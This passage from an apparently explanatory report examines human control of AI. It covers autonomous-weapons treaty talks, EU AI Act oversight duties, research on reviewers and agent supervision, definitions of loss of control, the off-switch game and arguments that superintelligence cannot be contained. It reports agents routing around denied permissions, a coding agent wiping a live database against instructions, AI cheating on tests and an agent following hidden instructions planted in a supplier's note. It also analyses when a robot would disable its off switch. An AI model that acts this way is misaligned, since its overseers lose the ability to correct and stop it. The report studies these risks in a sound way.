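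The Red Cross wants a treaty to go beyond existing law in two ways. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. It would also limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but the troops may have got off by the time the weapon strikes. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that people can't meaningfully control.

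Early on 21 November the conference agreed to a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and then recommend what legal form it should take, including whether to make it a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", but the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

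Writing an instrument goes further than listing its elements. But the states that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028, and armed forces will have had two more years to grow dependent on the weapons. According to Anews, campaigners see the General Assembly as an alternative, since no single state can block a decision there. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines also came from outside the CCW, after its members could not agree on a ban. Most of the world joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and five European members have since withdrawn because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also start without the United States, Russia and China.

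### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024, while in Lima for a summit, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had said this jointly with the United States. The statement created no inspections or legal duties. It was easy to agree to because leaders have little reason to want a machine that can start a nuclear war without their approval.

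The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, but much of what determines that decision happens earlier. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warning that AI could create "false confidence" in the information leaders rely on. If software reports that missiles will land in ten minutes, the president still makes the decision, but may have no way to check whether the report is true.

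In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this to be a false alarm and reported it as one. He had no authority to launch anything, so software could take over a job like his without breaching the Lima statement. The broader commitment that Britain, France and the United States made in 2022 would cover such a job, because they promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons.

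### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duty of human oversight, but it does not apply to military systems. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, which includes software for selecting job applicants, deciding who gets credit and assessing asylum claims. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

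The oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Providers can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

1. Understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour.
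2. Remain aware of automation bias, which the law describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output.
3. Interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools are available for this.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

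An extra rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If lawmakers consider this disproportionate, they can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do the most damage.

The article is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but a provider could probably meet the resulting duty with a clear warning and some training material. Reviewers who know about the bias can still defer to the machine, especially late in a long shift, and the article does not require anyone to measure how often they catch errors.

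A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles come close to requiring the match between responsibility, authority and ability that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed.

None of this is in force yet. An amending law postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, Europeans mostly have to rely on data-protection law, which gives them a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

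### Who must understand what, how fast, and who can stop it

| Rule | Words for the human role | Status in December 2026 | Who judges whether a system complies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Binding inside the Pentagon | The Pentagon |
| Experts' report, September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | Not binding | Each state, for now |
| Lima statement, 2024 | "Human control over the decision" | A political promise | Nobody |
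| Article 14 | "Effectively overseen" | Law, but not yet applicable | Usually the provider first, then regulators |

The rules are vague about who has to understand a system. Article 14 is the clearest, since it concerns the particular people assigned to oversee a system. But they need to understand only its "relevant" capacities and limitations, and the provider initially decides which are relevant. The directive requires that trained operators understand a weapon's controls, which is easier than understanding when the weapon will mistake a tractor for a tank. The philosophical account of tracing implies that it isn't enough for the manufacturer to know about such mistakes if the commander does not.

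Time is the largest omission. A caseworker who has to check 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has two minutes and 24 seconds for each, without a break. Article 14 requires that she be able to override the system, but it doesn't set a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases. A court or regulator could read "support" to include enough time. A fixed number of minutes in the law would be too crude, because some cases take seconds and others take a day. Lawmakers could instead require employers to show that reviewers catch errors planted among their cases, which would test whether they had enough time.

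The shortage of time is worse with weapons. If the commander's twenty drones all found radars within the same minute, someone approving each attack would have three seconds for each one. Armed forces would then have to slow the attack, send fewer drones or accept that the real decision came before launch. The phrase "control and human judgment" does not specify which of these they should do.

The power to stop a system helps only if stopping is safe and the command gets through. Article 14 calls for a safe state, but what is safe depends on where the system is. When the taxis in Wuhan halted as designed, some passengers were left on an elevated road. Under the American directive, a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator may not pick new targets by itself. A weapon approved as autonomous can presumably carry on within its permitted time and area after losing contact, even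 if the commander has since learned that there are civilians beside the radar.

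## Does a human reviewer control the outcome?

Most rules that require human control, including Article 14, rely on a person who can reject a machine's recommendation. That person controls the outcome only if she would decide differently when the machine is wrong. That depends on her working conditions as well as her legal powers.

### What a reviewer needs

Imagine a caseworker who reviews a program's recommendations on benefit claims. To do this effectively, she needs:

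1. Information that does not come from the program, such as the claimant's own letters. Otherwise she can judge only whether a recommendation sounds plausible.
2. Enough time to read it.
3. The competence to recognise a mistake, which usually means being able to decide the case herself.
4. The authority to overrule the program, without a manager marking her down for disagreeing too often.
5. A workable alternative. If the office has dismissed the staff who assessed claims by hand, switching off a faulty program leaves claimants without money, so she will be reluctant to do it.

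AI agents can undermine the fourth condition even when no manager interferes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to finish the job after a person denies them permission. If the person objected to the job itself and not just to one step, the refusal may have little effect.

### When review adds errors

A reviewer can miss a wrong recommendation or overturn a right one. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. The reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones, which removes 20 errors and leaves 30. She also overturns 3% of the 950 right ones, which adds 28.5 errors on average and brings the total to 58.5, more than the original 50.

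Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones she catches, and f the share of right ones she overturns. Assume that each case has two possible answers, so that overturning a wrong recommendation puts it right. For each recommendation, review removes c × e errors on average and adds f × (1 − e). It reduces errors when

c × e > f × (1 − e), which is the same as c / f > (1 − e) / e.

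When 5% of recommendations are wrong, the right-hand side is 19, so she has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. In the example she is about 13 times as likely. She would correct as many errors as she introduced if she caught 57% of the wrong recommendations, or if she overturned only 2.1% of the right ones.

The table shows what the same reviewer does to 1,000 recommendations from better and worse programs.

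| Share wrong | Errors without review | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors with review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

The reviewer helps only if more than about 7% of the program's recommendations are wrong. An office that switches to a more accurate program may therefore need better reviewers, although it will probably be tempted to hire cheaper ones.

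Counting errors equally can be misleading. At 5%, she prevents 20 errors and causes 28.5, so review still reduces total harm if the errors she prevents are on average more than 1.43 times as harmful as those she causes. Wrongly approving an air strike is usually far worse than wrongly delaying one, so a reviewer could increase the number of mistakes and still save lives.

Anyone testing reviewers has to measure both c and f. If an employer plants errors among the cases and counts only how many the reviewers catch, a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

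### What researchers had found by 2024

Automation bias lowers the share of errors a reviewer catches. It can make reviewers follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

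*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, a restriction an agency could avoid by having someone rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. Fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green reviewed the research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure.

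Two of his examples involve opposite mistakes. London police believed a live facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but frequently to detain people the software had recommended releasing. In a more positive example, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

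*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (a standardised difference, Hedges' g, of −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better at the task than the AI (0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

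In one of those experiments, the AI alone was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When classifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

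These results are averages over laboratory tasks, many of them simple classifications, and the experiments predate today's AI agents. Researchers also measured only some aspects of performance, such as accuracy or quality. A government might want a person to make the final decision for legal or moral reasons, even if the machine alone would make slightly fewer mistakes.

### Supervising AI agents

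An agent takes many steps before it hands over a result, so its supervisor has more to check than someone who reviews a single prediction. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

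In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond what the study required. The extra checks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases, and participants misread that evidence in five of them. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would.

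A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, people will be least careful with agents that rarely fail.

People who approve each action in advance can still approve unsafe ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor, and nothing in the request looks wrong. In the paper's experiment, volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt took about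 16 seconds to decide and approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

Real prompts can be even less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. Some reports involved both problems.

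Writing rules in advance might spare users constant prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach with 113 people who were not software professionals. They supervised a simulated agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of them outside its task. One group had to approve each action, a second relied on an AI reviewer, and a third wrote rules that allowed actions, prohibited them or required the agent to ask first.

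The group with rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than the group that had to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had settled little in advance and most decisions still came back to them. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that went beyond the task and weren't blocked. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since participants may have been happy for the agent to do a little extra.

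According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a more realistic case, in which a scientist worked with a team of AI agents on live experiments. The scientist caught 12% of the junior agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Other agents often found problems in code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. The scientist also made mistakes, and once said the team had collected no data when the files were already on disk.

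### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure the person was male. The officers also said the army knew from checking a sample that about 10% of the people Lavender marked were not the militants it was looking for.

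The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. The officers' accounts are detailed, but outsiders can't check them against the army's records. The army's statement describes what analysts were supposed to do, but some could have had that duty and still spent 20 seconds on it. Records of how long analysts took and how many targets they rejected would help resolve the dispute.

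If the officers' account is accurate, this review gave the reviewer very little control. Checking that a target is male can catch the error of marking a woman, but it would miss every civilian man. Volunteers in the invoice experiment also took close to twenty seconds to decide whether an agent could send a file.

### Can people review better?

Green's critics can reply that these studies mostly show the effects of bad working conditions, which employers and designers can change. Some evidence supports this, though it is stronger for some remedies than for others.

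Green accepts that training reduces automation bias but says it cannot eliminate it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 3.9% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice, compared with 9.0% of the general public. But cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, and they were not clearly better at accepting correct advice. In the programming study, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. One said the results had made him suspect a trap. He would have less reason to suspect one in ordinary work.

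It is unclear how much slowing down helps reviewers catch errors. Programmers who fixed a hidden defect spent 10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 for those who didn't, but the fix itself took some of that time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon 38 correct judgements, while right advice led them to correct 29 wrong ones. Time pressure didn't make them follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

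There is better evidence for selective escalation, which means sending people only the cases they are likely to judge better than the machine. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, much more often than the people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Letting people decide those cases raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when they could see the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict.

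People did not see the other 1,638 sentences under this arrangement, and the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of them. Even perfect reviewers could therefore have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. Selective escalation is only as reliable as the AI's estimates of its own uncertainty, and it does not catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

Showing reviewers more of the AI's work can also make them less accurate. When Jain and colleagues displayed the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence, people did worse on the sentences the AI had got wrong. As the reviewers gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than having no help.

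Hossain and colleagues tried a different display, which quoted the user's original restriction and explained in one statement what the pending action would do, given the earlier steps. People who used it approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, compared with 55.0% for the conventional prompt. They also blocked more legitimate requests, 14.2% instead of 8.3%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The new display did better than a plain chronological log of the same facts, but the difference could have been due to chance. The study had only 20 volunteers per display, and its analysis was exploratory.

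With either display, people were about 5.4 times as likely to block an unsafe request as a legitimate one. By the condition above, both displays would add errors if fewer than about 16% of requests were unsafe. Half were unsafe in the experiment, but if only 5% were, the new display would stop about 15 more unsafe actions per thousand requests than the conventional prompt and block about 55 more legitimate ones. That would be worthwhile if an unsafe action did at least 3.6 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one, as leaking a customer's data surely would.

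*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display with 12 people. The display helped them find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they wrongly accepted a result, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

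A likely reason is that the two displays drew on different sources. The display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked requirements as complete based on the agent's own reasoning, even when that reasoning was wrong. The invoice display used a separate record of what the agent had done. The caseworker's first condition applies here too, since she can't check a program using only its own account of its work.

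The separate record can also replace some human review. When Hossain and colleagues used it to block suspicious actions automatically, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little loss of legitimate work. Someone still has to write the restrictions the system enforces, but they can do it once, without hurrying, instead of answering a prompt every few minutes.

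### Who gets the blame

An organisation can still benefit from a reviewer who has little effect on the outcome, because it can blame her when something goes wrong. Green's example is the first known wrongful arrest in the United States caused by a faulty facial recognition match, when Detroit police arrested a Black man. The match was plainly incorrect, but the companies that made the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed".

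The investigators had done poor work, but the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, 960 of every 1,000 matches would be wrong. Even an investigator who caught 90% of the wrong matches and never rejected a right one would pass on 96 wrong matches and 40 right ones. If officers made an arrest for each, most of the arrests would be mistakes. The investigators were responsible for checking this match, but their superiors decided to use a system that would produce so many bad ones.

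Green also describes how organisations can promote an algorithm's accuracy but play down its influence when criticised. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm it used to decide what help jobseekers should get. When the public objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review.

The same can happen without any intention to deceive. Dissanayake and colleagues note that a programmer can remain formally responsible for an agent's code without understanding it well enough to evaluate it. This would fail the tracing condition, which requires the responsible person to understand what the system can do. The manager who sets the deadline or each reviewer's caseload may have much more influence than the reviewer over how many errors get through.

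Green would therefore require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before adopting it. This could be slow, and a trial of the oversight might not predict how reviewers behave after a year on the job. But if a trial had shown that reviewers would miss 60% of the errors, the agency would have little basis for blaming an individual reviewer who missed one.

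## Can people control AI that is more capable than they are?

Most of the reviewers in these studies were checking work they could have done themselves, so with more time or better information they could have caught more errors. People overseeing an AI system that is better than they are at its task may be unable to tell a good action from a harmful one, however long they look. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could control such a system, partly because they mean different things by control.

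### What counts as losing control

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no common definition of loss of control. Definitions from other industries did not provide one either. Car makers, for example, can use the term to mean a car swerving off the path its driver intended.

Two of the best-known definitions of loss of control both describe AI systems outside anyone's control, but they differ in what else they require. The 2025 International AI Safety Report used the term for AI systems that come to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the report's 2026 edition for much the same idea. The definition in a statement that experts signed in Shanghai in 2025 does not mention regaining control and instead ends with "posing catastrophic and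 existential risks". An AI system that endangered a whole country for a day before engineers stopped it would probably meet the Shanghai definition but not the Safety Report's.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower bar. It covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this arguably happens already. An AI system that cheats on a test is not reliably under its user's direction, and neither was a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after being told to change nothing.

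Definitions also differ over how capable the AI has to be. Some writers reserve the term for AI more intelligent than people, or for superintelligence. Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", a phrase that doesn't specify how capable. On his wording, a system that was very good at hacking and mediocre at everything else might qualify, but the database agent would qualify only if it was capable enough.

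Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They separate deviations from bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a US government threshold for national-level events. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the damage, and four of those ended in extinction.

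The table applies four of these definitions to two real cases and two invented ones. Several entries are judgement calls.

| Case | EU Code of Practice | Safety Report, 2025 | Shanghai statement | Stix and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A coding agent wipes a live database against instructions | Arguably | No | No | Deviation |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | No, because OpenAI could stop them | Probably not | Deviation, unless the losses were very large |
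| Invented: an AI system blacks out a country for a week before engineers stop it | Yes | Probably not | Probably | Bounded |
| Invented: copies of a weak model spread online, do little harm, and nobody can remove them | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence. Their scale has no obvious place for a permanent problem that costs little.

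A broad definition can make trivial failures sound like the start of a catastrophe, and Stix and colleagues worry that this would encourage people to raise false alarms. But if regulators wait for a case that meets the Safety Report's narrow definition, they will have no warning before a failure that nobody knows how to reverse.

Chin and colleagues think the trouble is that people define the loss without first defining control. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry, so controlling the land isn't enough for him. To be in control, people must be able to:

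1. Set goals, and change them later.
2. Notice what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
3. Cope with whatever gets in the way, which takes enough power, time and variety of responses.
4. Keep the goals of the system's parts sufficiently in line with their own.

On this account, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. The passengers stuck in Wuhan had lost control of their journey, although the taxis weren't pursuing anything. The account also implies that loss of control is very common and comes in degrees, as Chin and colleagues accept. That makes it useful for finding out what went wrong in a particular case, but less useful for deciding which cases should alarm a government.

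### A machine that leaves its off switch alone

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This may be difficult, because a machine pursuing a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off.

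*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), a paper by Russell and three colleagues, works out when a machine would have the opposite incentive. In its model, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her is U. It can act without consulting her, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

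Suppose she knows U and is perfectly rational. She allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. If the robot doesn't ask, it has to rely on the average value of U. Its expected gain from deferring to her is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

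For example, a gardening robot might think a tree is dead and want to cut it down. There is a 0.8 probability that felling the tree is worth +10 to the owner, and a 0.2 probability that she loves the tree and felling it is worth −20. If the robot cuts it down without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it asks first and leaves its off switch alone, she allows the felling only when it is good for her, so the expected value rises by 4 to 0.8 × 10 = 8.

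The robot defers because the owner's decision gives it information about what she wants, so it doesn't need to value obedience. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting for her would never be better than taking the better of its other two options.

The robot's incentive to ask shrinks as it becomes more confident. If it were 99% sure that the tree was dead and unloved, acting would be worth 9.7 and asking 9.9, a gain of only 0.2.

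### When the overseer makes mistakes

Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice a third of the time, whichever choice is right. Asking is then worth 0.8 × ⅔ × 10 − 0.2 × ⅓ × 20 = 4, the same as not asking. If she errs more often than that, the robot serves her better by disabling the switch, by its own estimate. For the robot that is 99% sure, asking and not asking would break even at an error rate of only about 2%.

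Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more favorable model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under this model, the gain in the gardening example would disappear if the owner wrongly saved the tree about 37% of the time and wrongly let the robot cut it down about 26% of the time.

Real reviewers can be good enough to make deferring worthwhile. The imaginary caseworker caught only 40% of a program's wrong recommendations and overturned 3% of the right ones, but a robot with the gardener's original beliefs would still gain 1.36 by deferring to her. The robot would gain nothing by deferring to a reviewer who approves everything, so any loss from waiting would be a reason not to ask.

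Sometimes a machine should not defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the toddler an off switch. An AI system much more capable than its overseers might treat them as the car should treat the toddler. If it is right about what they want, they lose little when it ignores them. But if it is confidently wrong, they need the switch most and it has the least reason to let them use it.

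Designers can't solve this by making a machine as uncertain as possible, because a robot gardener with no idea what its owner wanted would ask about every leaf. The trade-off also gets worse when a machine has more options, as a more capable one usually would.

Later versions of the game support the main result but don't remove this difficulty. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates her preferences and the robot estimates them. If she is not fully rational, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain about her preferences, and it may disable the switch even then.

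### What the off-switch game assumes

The most important assumption is that the robot is already trying to do what is good for the person. A machine with some other goal learns nothing useful from her decision, so the switch is only an obstacle to it. The game therefore shows how a well-motivated machine could remain correctable when it is unsure of the details, but not how to make a machine well-motivated. Today's AI agents don't explicitly calculate anything like U, so the theorem doesn't directly describe them.

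The overseer must also understand what she is approving, and the robot must describe it honestly. The volunteers in the invoice experiment often approved unsafe requests because nothing in them looked wrong. A more capable system could propose actions whose effects no overseer could work out.

The game has one decision and one source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if a robot could learn what the person wants in another way, it might disable the off switch, find out more and then decide for itself. An AI model trained on vast amounts of human writing has many other ways to learn what people want.

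In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a property called shutdown instructability, a form of the requirement that a system follow its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They show that a system with this property shuts down when it should, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. This gives designers a precise goal, but they still have to build a very capable system that has the property and find a way to confirm that it does.

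### Does computer science rule out control?

Some researchers think nobody ever could. The best-known formal argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, and relies on the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing independently showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, which will happen. The argument uses this as follows:

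1. Suppose someone has a checker that takes any program, with any input, and always determines correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T halts. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T halts.
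4. This would solve the halting problem for every T, which is impossible. So the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program a computer can run and has at least one way to harm people. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the proof is sound. But the proof concerns a checker that has to be right about every possible program, and nobody needs such a checker to control one system.

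A program that prints "hello" and stops will certainly halt, despite the halting theorem. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that the theorem leaves room for a procedure that gives the right answer for some inputs. Engineers can also choose to write programs that are easy to check, for example by adding a timer that ends the program after an hour.

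A checker can also reject every program it cannot prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as contained only if the control strategy stops it when it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. Their theorem does not rule out a checker that drops the second requirement. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs along with the harmful ones. At the extreme, it could reject every program, which would be safe but useless. The practical question is how capable a system can be while people can still prove it safe.

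Engineers already use formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets a specification, for jobs such as scheduling trains. It works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues think a machine that could help with epidemics or poverty would be beyond such methods, because it would have to take in information about the whole world. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about current techniques and what people want from AI, and it doesn't follow from the halting problem.

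The paper illustrates the difficulty with tiny theoretical machines that have only five internal states. About 40 of them seemed to run for ever, although nobody had been able to prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining five-state case. There is still no general method, and machines with six states are much harder, but it is encouraging that patient work on particular machines succeeded.

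The theorem also applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off events that lead to nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Since the theorem applies equally to both, if their doubt is right, the reason must be something about superintelligence itself, such as its ability to find harmful actions that nobody foresaw.

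### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, draws on arguments from several fields to conclude that people can't fully control advanced AI. He starts with the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before putting great effort into it, and he found no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable. That is a good reason for caution before building a superintelligence, but it isn't evidence that control is impossible, since he found no rigorous proof of that in the earlier literature either.

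He also argues that no kind of control gives people both safety and authority. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" There are four ways the car could respond:

- Under explicit control it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
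- Under delegated control it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it has decided that the passenger needs exercise.

A self-driving car that follows orders literally is dangerous, but if it instead chooses what is best for its passengers, they no longer control it. Yampolskiy concludes that people can have control or safety but not both, partly because they may give malicious or contradictory orders.

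The two middle cars are a problem for this conclusion. A passenger whose car pulls over at the first safe place has lost very little control, and most people would prefer that car to one that stopped in a fast lane. The philosophical account of meaningful control would favour it too, since the car responds to the passenger's reasons as well as her words. Yampolskiy could answer that a superintelligence would face far harder choices than where to park, and that its guesses about what people really want would gradually replace their decisions. That is a serious worry about how people would use such a system and how often they would correct it, but it doesn't prove that every arrangement must fail.

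His standard of success is also extremely high. He wrote that for risks to humanity's existence "there is no such thing as partial safety". A system with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe and one with a one-in-a-million chance would both fail this test, even though building the second would be far safer.

Yampolskiy admits that some programs are completely controllable, such as one that plays noughts and crosses. He deliberately concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He also quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who is very pessimistic about AI. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who calls safe superintelligence impossible is making a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Nobody has produced one, but Yampolskiy also quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that early failures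 to solve a problem are weak evidence that it can't be solved.

One argument in Yampolskiy's collection would still hold even if someone found a safe design. Someone else could remove the safety features from a copy, or independently build a system without any, and then distribute it. Proving that one system is safe wouldn't prevent this. Whether people could prevent it depends on the same things as other forms of restraint, such as how many groups are able to do it and whether others can detect them.

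### Aguirre's slow chief executive

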